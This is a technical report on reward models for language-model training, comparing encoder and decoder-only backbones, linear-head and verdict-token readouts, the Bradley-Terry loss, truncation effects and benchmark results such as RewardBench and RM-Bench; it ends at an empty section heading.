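# Decoder-only language models and classifier heads as reward models

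## Preference data, reward models and how they are tested

A reward model is a neural network that estimates how much people would like a language model's answer. Most reward models return a number, called the reward, which is higher for better answers; some take two answers and indicate the better one. Developers need them because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. A network trained on enough of these choices can judge answers in their place, and score far more text than they could read.

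The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labellers. Next, the labellers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to adjust the language model so that its answers earned higher rewards. Researchers call the language model in this step the policy. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

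*Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, since both supply the reward. But developers have to train the reward model on data, so its rewards can be wrong. They also use reward models outside RLHF, to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers (best-of-N selection).

### Preference pairs

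Suppose a user asks an assistant for a vegetarian dinner for six, and the assistant suggests a mushroom lasagne. The user then mentions that one guest cannot eat gluten. One reply keeps the lasagne but uses rice-flour pasta and thickens the sauce with cornflour. Another recommends serving the lasagne with garlic bread. A labeller picks the reply with the rice-flour pasta. A preference pair consists of the conversation through the user's last message, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. The garlic bread reply is fluent English, and a reader who skipped the message about gluten might well have picked it.

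Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected dialogue data of this kind at Anthropic. Crowdworkers talked with a language model and chose between two replies at each step. Some had to choose the more helpful and honest reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and had to choose the more harmful reply. Reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, while models trained on a mixture learned both. A reward model therefore learns the choices that particular people made under particular instructions, and "human preference" is shorthand for those choices.

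The labeller can be a language model instead of a human. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to rate every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The ratings yield about 340,000 pairs. UltraFeedback is a common source of training data.

### The Bradley-Terry model

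The usual way of getting from choices to scores goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons. Their model assumes that each item has an underlying strength, and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. Write c for the score of the chosen answer and r for the score of the rejected one. The probability of the choice is then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c − r))),

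which is the logistic function of the difference c − r. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the chosen answer pulls ahead. The loss for a pair is −log P, with the natural logarithm. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible, which amounts to making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

If a chosen answer scores 1.5 and a rejected one scores 0.5, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, P is 1/1.37, or about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, P would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. With the right order and a difference of 5, the loss would be under 0.01, so pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to further training.

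The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability of 0.73 and the same loss of 0.31, and adding any constant to all scores leaves both values unchanged. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. Under this loss, a score of zero therefore has no particular meaning, and a poem with a reward of 1.5 is not necessarily better than a computer program with a reward of 0.5.

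When labellers rank K answers, each ranking gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used between 4 and 9 answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. Because these pairs overlap heavily, the team kept each prompt's pairs together in training to avoid overfitting. The basic loss doesn't account for how strongly a labeller preferred one answer. Meta's Llama 2 team added this information by subtracting a margin from the score difference, but Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements.

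### Backbone and readout

The Bradley-Terry formula takes scores as input but does not specify how to compute them. In the designs compared here, a pretrained network (the backbone) processes the text, and a further step (the readout) turns the result into a reward.

The backbone is a Transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer updates the hidden states, using a mechanism called attention to mix in information from other tokens. In an encoder, such as BERT or DeBERTa, every token can attend to every other token. In a decoder-only model, such as GPT or Llama, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This restriction suits text generation because the model learns by predicting the next token, which it could simply copy if it could attend to later tokens. Encoders instead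 learn by filling in masked tokens.

Most encoders and decoders differ in size and training data, so it is hard to tell how much the choice between them matters by itself. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed those differences by training matched encoders and decoders, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same recipe. The encoders were better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders were better at generation. Further training a decoder on the encoder's objective did not close the gap. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion that had been converted this way. The experiment did not include reward modelling, but scoring an answer seems more like classification than generation, so encoders might do well at equal size. However, the decoder-only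 models that developers turn into reward models are often many times larger than any model in the experiment.

A decoder-only language model ends in an output layer that converts a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, from which next-token probabilities are computed. To build a linear-head reward model, developers typically replace this layer with a much smaller one whose single output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with learned weights. A hidden state of 1,024 numbers needs 1,024 weights, a negligible addition to the backbone, though training normally adjusts the backbone too. The attention pattern affects which token's hidden state the head should read. In the classification experiments of *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong* (2026), the head reads the first token in encoders and the last non-padding token in decoders, where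 only the last token can attend to the whole text.

Other readouts keep the language model's output layer. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) puts both answers into one prompt, asks for "A" or "B", and uses the probability of each letter as the judgement. The table lists this design and the others.

| Design | Backbone | Readout | Usual input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small encoder with a linear head | Encoder | One number from the first token's hidden state | One answer |
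| Decoder-only model with a linear head | Decoder-only | One number from the last token's hidden state | One answer |
| Verdict-token reward model | Decoder-only | Probability of a word such as "A" or "Yes" | Often two answers |
| Implicit reward model | Decoder-only | Change in the answer's log-probability relative to a reference model | One answer |
| Reasoning reward model | Decoder-only | Verdict after a written analysis | Often two answers |

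"Classifier head" is another name for the linear head, a readout, while "decoder-only" describes a backbone. Most linear-head reward models today have both, so the choice people sometimes frame as "a classifier head against a decoder-only model" mixes two comparisons. In November 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared their own system with six scalar reward models, their term for linear-head models and close relatives, in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. All six have decoder-only backbones, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

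The standard categories for reward models describe the readout and omit the backbone. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, sort the field into discriminative, generative and implicit reward models. If a small DeBERTa with a linear head loses to a large Llama that answers "A" or "B", the cause could be the attention pattern, the readout, the size or the training data. Separating these causes takes an experiment that holds the backbone fixed and changes the readout, or the reverse.

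### Accuracy and the benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare reward models by accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. People disagree about which answer is better, which limits how high accuracy can go. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling on older human-labelled test sets at 60 to 70% for this reason, so a score of 68% on such a set may be close to the best any model can do.

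Accuracy also depends on where the test pairs come from. An in-distribution test uses pairs from the same source as the training data, with similar prompts, similar answers and the same kind of labeller. A difference in any of these is a distribution shift. Wang and colleagues trained a linear-head model and a verdict-token model on the same collection of pairs. The linear-head model was more accurate on 1,000 held-out pairs from that collection, but the verdict-token model was more accurate on about 3,000 pairs from other sources. The team calls the result preliminary, but it is reason enough to check which kind of test produced any accuracy figure.

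Their outside test was RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in the 2024 paper. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected answer, divided into chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning sections. Its builders looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the preference, such as a bug in a program or a factual mistake, so disagreement among labellers matters less than in the older sets.

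*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first RewardBench, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it. Its 1,865 prompts cover factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, focus and ties, and about 70% of them are previously unreleased questions from real users. Outside the ties section, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to 25%. The ties section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well there if it scores every right answer above the wrong ones and gives the right answers similar scores.

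*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for a different weakness, the tendency of reward models to favour long and well-formatted text. Each of its roughly 1,300 prompts comes with a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer has a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "hard" comparisons, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A Skywork reward model, among the strongest of its time, scored 46.6% on these, which is below chance.

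RewardBench and RM-Bench can put the same two models in opposite order. In the results of Chen and colleagues, a linear-head model on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scores 93.8% on RewardBench and 67.3% on RM-Bench. Their own reasoning reward model, on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, scores 87.2% and 75.7%. Someone who looked at only one of the two benchmarks would come away with a firm and possibly wrong view of which design is better. (The two models also differ in backbone and training data, so even both benchmarks together cannot isolate the readout.)

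### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer received a reward of 4.48, and a copy made false by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" received 4.47. The reward model's ranking of this pair counts as a success, although a difference of 0.01 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of about 0.502. A longer version of the false answer received 4.66. Training a policy on these rewards would do almost nothing to favor correct physics and would somewhat favor longer answers.

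Accuracy also gives every wrong ranking the same weight. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved in a simplified setting that the harm from a wrong reward depends on the policy. A wrong reward for an answer the policy almost never produces hardly affects training. An undeservedly low reward for a mediocre but likely answer can even help, because it keeps the policy from getting stuck on that answer. When the team weighted ranking errors by their expected harm, the resulting metrics usually predicted the outcome of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

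Benchmark scores only loosely predict how good the trained policy will be. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Evan Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top reward models and the results of RLHF with them. Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-N selection across 113 reward models. But when they ran PPO with 17 reward models, those with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy descended from different base models, even if the reward model had a top score. They advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to a backbone related to one's own policy, instead of downloading the top-scoring model.

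## Small encoders with a linear head

The smallest reward models in common use put a linear head on an encoder with a few hundred million parameters. They are attractive because they need little compute. EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a 184-million-parameter model that a single developer published in 2026, takes about 40 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary CPU. The best-known examples do badly on text unlike their training data, sometimes far worse than chance. It is hard to say why, because the early models combined a small backbone, a short input limit and a narrow set of preference pairs, any of which could be responsible.

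### From conversation to score

Software first flattens the conversation into one string, usually with markers that show who wrote each message, and adds the reply that needs a score. A tokenizer splits the string into tokens and discards whatever exceeds the window, the largest number of tokens that the model accepts. The encoder computes a hidden state for each remaining token. The head needs a single vector, so a step called pooling picks the first token's hidden state or averages the hidden states of all tokens. With h for the pooled vector and w for the learned weights, the reward is

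s = w · h + b.

The learned constant b cancels in any comparison of two replies. In DeBERTa-v3-large, the encoder behind the best-known models of this kind, h has 1,024 numbers. (Its standard implementation also passes the first token's hidden state through one more small layer before the multiplication.)

The model scores the competing reply separately, using the same steps. In EvalForge's example, the question is what causes the seasons. An answer about the tilt of the Earth's axis scores −1.09, and one that blames the Earth's distance from the Sun scores −2.31. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference of 1.22 into a probability of 0.77. EvalForge then divides the difference by 1.167, a correction that many developers skip. This factor is fitted on held-out pairs so that the probabilities match how often the model is right. The correction lowers the probability to 0.74 in this example,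 and it never changes which answer ranks higher.

Truncation can do more damage than any of the later steps. Suppose a conversation has eight messages of 120 tokens each, or 960 tokens in total. In the first message, the user asks for help with a dinner and mentions that one guest cannot eat gluten. The eighth is the reply to be scored. A 512-token window leaves out 448 tokens, or slightly more with special tokens. If the software discards the oldest text, it removes messages 1 to 3 and the first 88 tokens of message 4. The reward model then has to score a gluten-free menu against a menu with garlic bread. Better labels or more training would not help, because the input no longer mentions that a guest cannot eat gluten.

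Discarding the newest text is worse, because the input then ends 32 tokens into message 5, before the reply begins. Both candidate replies therefore produce the same input and the same score. The pair contributes nothing to training, because the gradient that raises the chosen score cancels the gradient that lowers the rejected one.

A common compromise is to pass the conversation and the reply as two segments and shorten the longer one. The default setting in Hugging Face's tokenizers removes tokens from the end of that segment. In the example, this cuts the conversation from 840 tokens to 392. It keeps the gluten message and the whole reply but drops messages 5 to 7, including message 7, which the reply answers.

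### OpenAssistant's DeBERTa and PairRM

In early 2023 OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chat assistant, released a reward model based on DeBERTa-v3-large. It has 435 million parameters and a 512-token limit. Its repository, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), lists four sources of training data: human comparisons of summaries, human comparisons of answers from OpenAI's web-browsing model WebGPT, a synthetic instruction set, and the dialogues that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic.

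The accompanying model card, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, gives validation accuracies of 71.5% on the summaries, 61.6% on the WebGPT answers, 69.3% on Anthropic's dialogues and 99.9% on the synthetic set. OpenAssistant suspects that the last figure is so high because some surface pattern in the synthetic pairs reveals the better answer. If so, the model learns little about quality from them.

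PairRM uses the same backbone but takes the instruction and two answers as one input and returns a score for each answer. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) introduced it to rank the outputs of several language models so that the best ones could be fused. Because the encoder's attention covers both answers, the model can compare them phrase by phrase before pooling. This approach needs more passes when there are many candidates. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 passes, while scoring each answer separately takes ten.

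The project's first ranker, LLM-Blender's *pair-ranker*, allowed 128 tokens for the instruction and 128 for each answer. PairRM allows 1,224 for the instruction and 412 for each of the two answers, a total of 2,048, which is enough for the whole dinner conversation.

LLM-Blender trained PairRM on six collections of human preferences and compared it with much larger models. On human judgements of MT-Bench conversations, where random guessing gets 34%, PairRM agreed with people 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the 13-billion-parameter reward model UltraRM and about 64% for GPT-4. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, PairRM scored 84.6%, UltraRM 83.7% and GPT-4 88.7%. These are good results for a model with 0.4 billion parameters.

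### Results on RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues tested both models for the first RewardBench paper in 2024. The table gives percent accuracy on the chat section (first five rows) and the hard chat section (remaining rows).

| Subset | Pairs | OpenAssistant DeBERTa | PairRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval Easy | 100 | 99.0 | 96.0 |
| AlpacaEval Length | 95 | 41.1 | 75.8 |
| AlpacaEval Hard | 95 | 96.8 | 97.9 |
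| MT-Bench Easy | 28 | 100.0 | 92.9 |
| MT-Bench Medium | 40 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | 100.0 | 64.9 |
| LLMBar Natural | 100 | 53.0 | 78.0 |
| LLMBar Neighbor | 134 | 5.2 | 42.5 |
| LLMBar GPTInst | 92 | 7.6 | 31.5 |
| LLMBar GPTOut | 47 | 0.0 | 57.4 |
| LLMBar Manual | 46 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

DeBERTa does poorly on one ordinary chat subset, AlpacaEval Length. Lambert and colleagues built this subset from the answers of two language models that differ greatly in ability but have the same average answer length, so that a reward model cannot use length as a proxy for quality. More than ten of the reward models they tested scored above 90% on it. DeBERTa ranked 39 of the 95 pairs correctly, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. If DeBERTa relies on length, that would explain why it does so well on the neighbouring subsets and so badly on this one, but the scores alone are not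 enough to show that it does.

In the adversarial LLMBar subsets, the rejected answers look good on the surface but respond to a slightly different request. DeBERTa ranked 7 of 134 Neighbor pairs correctly and none of the 93 pairs in the last two rows. Guessing would get about half of them right, so some cue must be making the model prefer the rejected answers, and their polish is the obvious candidate.

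Some of DeBERTa's other scores look more like the result of a fault than a judgement of quality. The reasoning section includes coding problems in six programming languages, where the rejected program contains a bug. DeBERTa scored 100.0% in Python, 90.9% in JavaScript and 0.6% in C++, a pattern that no plausible knowledge of programming would produce. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes truncation problems, scores that vary with batch size and faulty implementations of popular reward models, and has a section on problems with DeBERTa. The extreme scores, high or low, therefore deserve little weight, including the perfect ones on MT-Bench.

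The overall result is similar on RewardBench 2, a newer test by Malik and colleagues. EvalForge cites an official average of 32.0 for the OpenAssistant model, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on most of the benchmark. It scores 50.3 in mathematics but only 27.7 in focus and 26.9 in precise instruction-following.

### Narrow preference data

Two OpenAssistant releases come close to a controlled experiment on training data. Both versions of the model use the DeBERTa-v3-large backbone, but the first version's repository, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large*, lists only three of the four data sources, omitting Anthropic's dialogues. On those dialogues, the first version scored 55.6% and the second 69.3%, while accuracy on the summaries and the WebGPT answers changed by less than a point. The encoder could evidently learn to judge dialogue when trained on it. Because this gain was on a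 source added to the training data, the releases do not show whether a broader mixture also helps with unseen sources.

EvalForge provides a second comparison. Its developer trained DeBERTa-v3-base on 60,700 UltraFeedback pairs. The resulting model scored 70.3% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 60.1% for the OpenAssistant model, which is more than twice as large. On RewardBench 2, the OpenAssistant model scores higher, and the EvalForge model falls to 25.3. The developer concludes that each model is good on the distribution it was trained on, which seems right, although the two also differ in size.

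Decoder-only reward models with narrow training fail in much the same way. In the RewardBench results, a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA reward model named after the Anthropic dialogue set scores 75.7% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, above DeBERTa's 70.9%, but its overall score is 48.8, below DeBERTa's 54.3. Beaver-7B, another decoder-only reward model, scores 45.4 overall.

PairRM ranked the refusal higher in 1% of pairs where the right choice was to refuse an offensive request, but it was right 95.2% of the time when the request merely contained an alarming word and deserved an answer. UltraRM, a decoder, also shows this pattern, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a focus on helpfulness without a strong notion of safety. These failures are therefore not peculiar to encoders, though this doesn't prove that data is the whole explanation.

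### Short windows

Truncation removes information from long conversations, as the dinner example shows, but it is less clear how much this contributes to poor benchmark scores. In the most direct test, EvalForge's developer scored the same 1,987 UltraFeedback pairs with a 512-token limit and again with a 1,024-token limit. Accuracy rose from 70.26% to 70.46%, a net gain of about four pairs, even though 39% of the pairs had at least one side longer than 512 tokens.

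That result is useful evidence about long answers but provides little evidence about long conversations. UltraFeedback consists of instructions with answers of varying length, so the shorter limit mostly cuts off the end of an answer whose quality is already apparent, and rarely removes a requirement. The model had also never trained on inputs longer than 512 tokens. A fair test would train the same encoder once with a short window and once with a long one, on conversations where the answer depends on an early message.

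Encoders can handle more than 512 tokens. PairRM can accept four times as much text with the same backbone because DeBERTa represents the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. Compute better explains the short limit. EvalForge's developer needed about 1.7 hours per pass over the data at 512 tokens on one consumer graphics card. At 1,024 tokens the estimate was 9 to 12 hours, and the run crashed before it saved anything. ModernBERT, an encoder from 2024, accepts 8,192 tokens, enough to fit the dinner conversation eight times. But since preference pairs usually differ only in the final reply, a longer window alone may not teach a model to use an early constraint.

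### Tiny Reward Models

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) provides the best evidence that small encoders can judge answers well. Pan started from the 150-million- and 400-million-parameter versions of ModernBERT and first tried the conventional design, with a classification head on either the first token's hidden state or the average of all tokens' hidden states. The results were disappointing, as were those from labelling every token of an answer as good or bad.

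The version that worked has the encoder fill in a masked word, as it did in pretraining. The input contains an instruction, such as to judge by mathematical or programming accuracy, followed by both answers, labeled 0 and 1. It ends with a sentence that identifies the better answer by its label, which is masked. Training raises the probability of the correct label at the mask. In this report's terms, the model is an encoder with a verdict-token readout, a combination that the usual categories omit.

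Pan added two techniques that limit how far training can change the backbone. She froze some of the lower layers to preserve their general representation of language. In some runs she also used DoRA, which splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and updates the direction through a small number of extra parameters. She trained specialist models for chat, reasoning and safety, and one model for all three. The table shows their accuracy in percent on RewardBench, with the ordinary and hard chat sections merged under "chat".

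| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large specialists | 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| Small specialists | 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Single large model | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The reasoning specialist slightly outperforms a model 175 times its size. Both reasoning specialists in the table used DoRA, which beat full fine-tuning on this task. Pan takes this as a sign that the encoder already had much of the necessary ability and that light training brought it out. Whatever the explanation, the 91.2% score on buggy programs and faulty mathematics suggests that a 400-million-parameter encoder can know enough to judge reasoning.

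The mean of 86.4% needs careful interpretation because it comes from three separate models, and a system using them would have to know in advance which kind of question it faced. The single large model scores almost 11 points lower, behind even the three small specialists. Pan also tried averaging the specialists' weights, but this did not produce a model that did well on every kind of question. Her models also compare the two answers side by side, while the standard RewardBench procedure scores them separately. She acknowledges that this makes the comparison uneven, but argues that real applications could use the same setup.

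Her chat figures for older models have a problem. She gives the OpenAssistant DeBERTa 82.8% for merged chat, which would put it ahead of her own specialist, but weighting the results of Lambert and colleagues by the number of pairs gives about 49%. If the 49% figure is used, the new encoder scores nearly 30 points higher than the old one, though the different input format accounts for an unknown part of the gap.

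The large specialist still did worst on chat. Pan suggests two reasons: the decoder-only models had already been fine-tuned on conversations, and good public preference data for conversation is scarce. She tested the first by training the encoder for one pass over OpenAssistant's second conversation dataset, and chat accuracy rose from 78.8% to 83.9%. So unfamiliarity with conversation explains some of the deficit. She did not test the second reason. She also didn't measure what each part of her method contributes, so the advantage over the linear head could come from the masked word, the instruction, the side-by-side input or some mixture of these.

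### One vector and a fixed backbone

Pooling is another possible cause of the gap between small encoders and larger models, but it cannot explain the gap by itself. A small encoder's linear head receives all its information about a long conversation and reply through one vector, but so does the linear head on a decoder-only model. Pan's model also predicts the masked number from the hidden state at a single position. The difference could lie in how much useful information the backbone puts into that vector.

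Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, tested this without training the language model at all. They ran each text through Gemma-2B, a decoder-only language model, and saved one embedding, a vector of 2,048 numbers. The reward model was a separate three-layer network with 256 hidden units and fewer than 0.6 million parameters. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-2B as reward models in the usual way.

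The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Three language models generated ten answers to each prompt, and an existing reward model labelled them in place of humans. This let the team vary the labels' error rate, from about 5% to about 45%, and their number, from 500 to 10,000 pairs. The results therefore measure agreement with that reward model, not with people.

On the harmlessness data, the tiny network consistently matched the fine-tuned models, even when labels were few or unreliable, and its results varied less from run to run. On the helpfulness data, fine-tuned Gemma-2B was better, and it gained more from additional and cleaner labels. A fixed vector was thus enough to recognise harmful answers, but fine-tuning the backbone that produces the vector improved judgments of helpfulness.

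Training a reward model on embeddings from 10,000 samples and evaluating it on 4,000 took 28 seconds on a CPU. The same work with Gemma-2B took 4,755 seconds on a GPU, even with a fine-tuning method that updates few parameters. If the embeddings come from the language model that wrote the answers, they are already computed during generation, so scoring doesn't require a second large model.

The most direct evidence about pretraining is the comparison with GPT-2, in which the tiny network on frozen Gemma embeddings beat a fully trained GPT-2 reward model in every scenario. Both backbones are decoder-only, so the attention pattern cannot explain the difference. Gemma, the larger and more recent model, had learned more about language in pretraining, and this helped more than being able to train GPT-2's weights. None of these studies ran the matching experiment with encoders, holding the preference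 data fixed and varying only the pretraining. Lack of pretraining knowledge is therefore a well-supported explanation for weak backbones in general, but it is untested for DeBERTa.

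## Decoder-only models with a linear head

A large language model learns far more in pretraining than DeBERTa does, and developers can give it the same kind of linear head. This is now the standard design for reward models that return a number. These models' benchmark scores rose sharply between 2024 and 2025 while the head stayed the same, which is evidence about whether the head or the preference data limits reward models.

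### Building the model

Developers usually start from an instruction-tuned model, which has already learned to answer requests. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early trials at NVIDIA, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B was a better starting point than the pretrained version.

The next step is to replace the output layer with the linear head. In Llama 3.1 8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so this replaces about 525 million weights with 4,096 new ones, which start at random values.

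To score a reply, software appends it to the conversation, adds the marker that ends an assistant's turn, and runs the text through the network. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual readout, which is much like that of a small encoder. The head takes the top layer's hidden state h at the end marker and returns h · w, where w is the head's weights.

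The head reads the end of the text because, in a decoder, only the last token can attend to all of it. In the dinner conversation, the hidden state at the word "gluten" is the same whichever reply follows, so it holds no information about the reply. A hidden state halfway through a reply about lasagne holds no information about the garlic bread in the reply's last sentence. The end marker is the same token after every reply, so differences in its hidden state come from the text before it. If truncation removes the marker, the head scores a kind of hidden state that may have been rare in training. In *Would I Lie To You?*, Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024) trace the convention of reading the end of the text to OpenAI's first GPT, which classified texts this way.

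Training with the Bradley-Terry loss then adjusts either all the weights or a small set of extra weights called an adapter. LoRA, a common adapter method, freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it in the form of a product of two thin matrices. At rank 32, the correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix needs about 262,000 weights, while the matrix itself has 16.8 million.

At the start of training, the reward model still has everything that pretraining stored in the backbone, including facts, programming knowledge and the ability to relate an answer to a request. But it no longer has the layer that turned hidden states into words, so it can't write out a reason for its score. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the ranking, so training can erase information that isn't needed for the ranking.

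Huo and colleagues provide some evidence of such losses. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier to recognise harmless replies from the final hidden state. The classifier was right 78.1% of the time with Llama 2 13B Chat, which has no reward training, but only 54.5% with UltraRM, which is the same size. UltraRM's focus on helpfulness may explain the gap, although the two models may not have started from identical weights. In another family, accuracy was higher with the reward model: 90.9% with GPM, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 80.4% with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Preference training can apparently make the same kind of information easier or harder to recover from the hidden state, probably depending on which preference pairs are used.

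### How a random head damages features

The head's weights also start out random, so its scores are meaningless early in training, yet the loss already changes the backbone to suit those weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyzed the consequences mathematically for a simple two-layer network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

For example, suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the right output is twice their sum. Pretraining has produced the ideal feature, the sum, so the head only has to learn to multiply it by 2. In every training example, though, the second number is 0. If training changes only the head, the head still learns to multiply by 2, and the network gives the right output for every pair.

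If training also changes the feature, in very small steps and with the head's weight starting at 0, the head's weight rises to about 1.25 and the feature's weight on the first number grows from 1 to about 1.6. Their product is 2, so the network fits the training data perfectly. The feature's weight on the second number is still 1, because no training example involved that number. For the input (0, 1), the network therefore returns 1.25 instead of 2. Training changed the feature only in the directions that the data covers, so the head's weight is too small for the others.

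Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern on ten image datasets with distribution shifts. Training the whole network gave 85% accuracy on familiar data and 59% on shifted data, while training only the head gave 83% and 66%. They recommend training the head alone first and then the whole network, which beat ordinary fine-tuning by 10 points on the shifted data. Full fine-tuning does worse than training only the head when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. When the features were poorer or the test data resembled the training data, full fine-tuning could be more accurate.

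### Keeping the text-generation loss

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, looked for this damage in reward models and proposed a different remedy. They kept the language model's output layer and put the reward head beside it, so that both read the same hidden states. The training loss is

(1 − α) × reward loss + α × text-generation loss.

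The reward loss is the Bradley-Terry loss. In the version that proved most stable, the text-generation loss falls as the output layer gives the chosen reply a higher probability. The text-generation loss has a weight α of only 0.01, or 0.001 with a purely linear head, but this is enough to penalise changes that would make the hidden states useless for generating text.

The team trained Gemma 2B on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large mixture of public preference data. For unseen data, they used HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the human judgements of MT-Bench conversations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

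| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary training | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | With text-generation loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
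| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text-generation loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary training does worse than a frozen backbone on HHH-Alignment, as the theory predicts, but the two are level on MT-Bench. By 40,000 pairs, ordinary training is ahead on all three tests, so the net harm from a random head seems to occur mainly with small datasets. The text-generation loss still helps at 400,000 pairs, more on unseen data (6.4 and 2.2 points) than on familiar data (1.1 points).

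The frozen and regularised models in this table have a small nonlinear head, while the ordinary ones have a linear head, so the comparison changes both the training method and the head. Yang and colleagues also tested their loss with a linear head on RewardBench. The average rose from 68.2 to 78.3 for Mistral 7B trained on 40,000 pairs, and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. Much of the first gain comes from the reasoning section, where the score rose from 57.9 to 82.5. But the score on that section varies widely with changes to the training loss. Softening the labels in ordinary training raised it to 79.7, and adding a margin lowered it to 43.6.

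It is also unclear why the method works. The extra loss preserves old features, but it also trains the backbone to generate the chosen replies, and the experiments do not separate these effects. A later paper, *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, instead attributes poor performance on unseen inputs mainly to excessive variation in the length of the hidden-state vectors. Since the reward is h · w, doubling the length of h without changing its direction doubles the reward. The proposed remedy pushes the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero, which restrains extreme values.

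### Ratings, preferences and the loss

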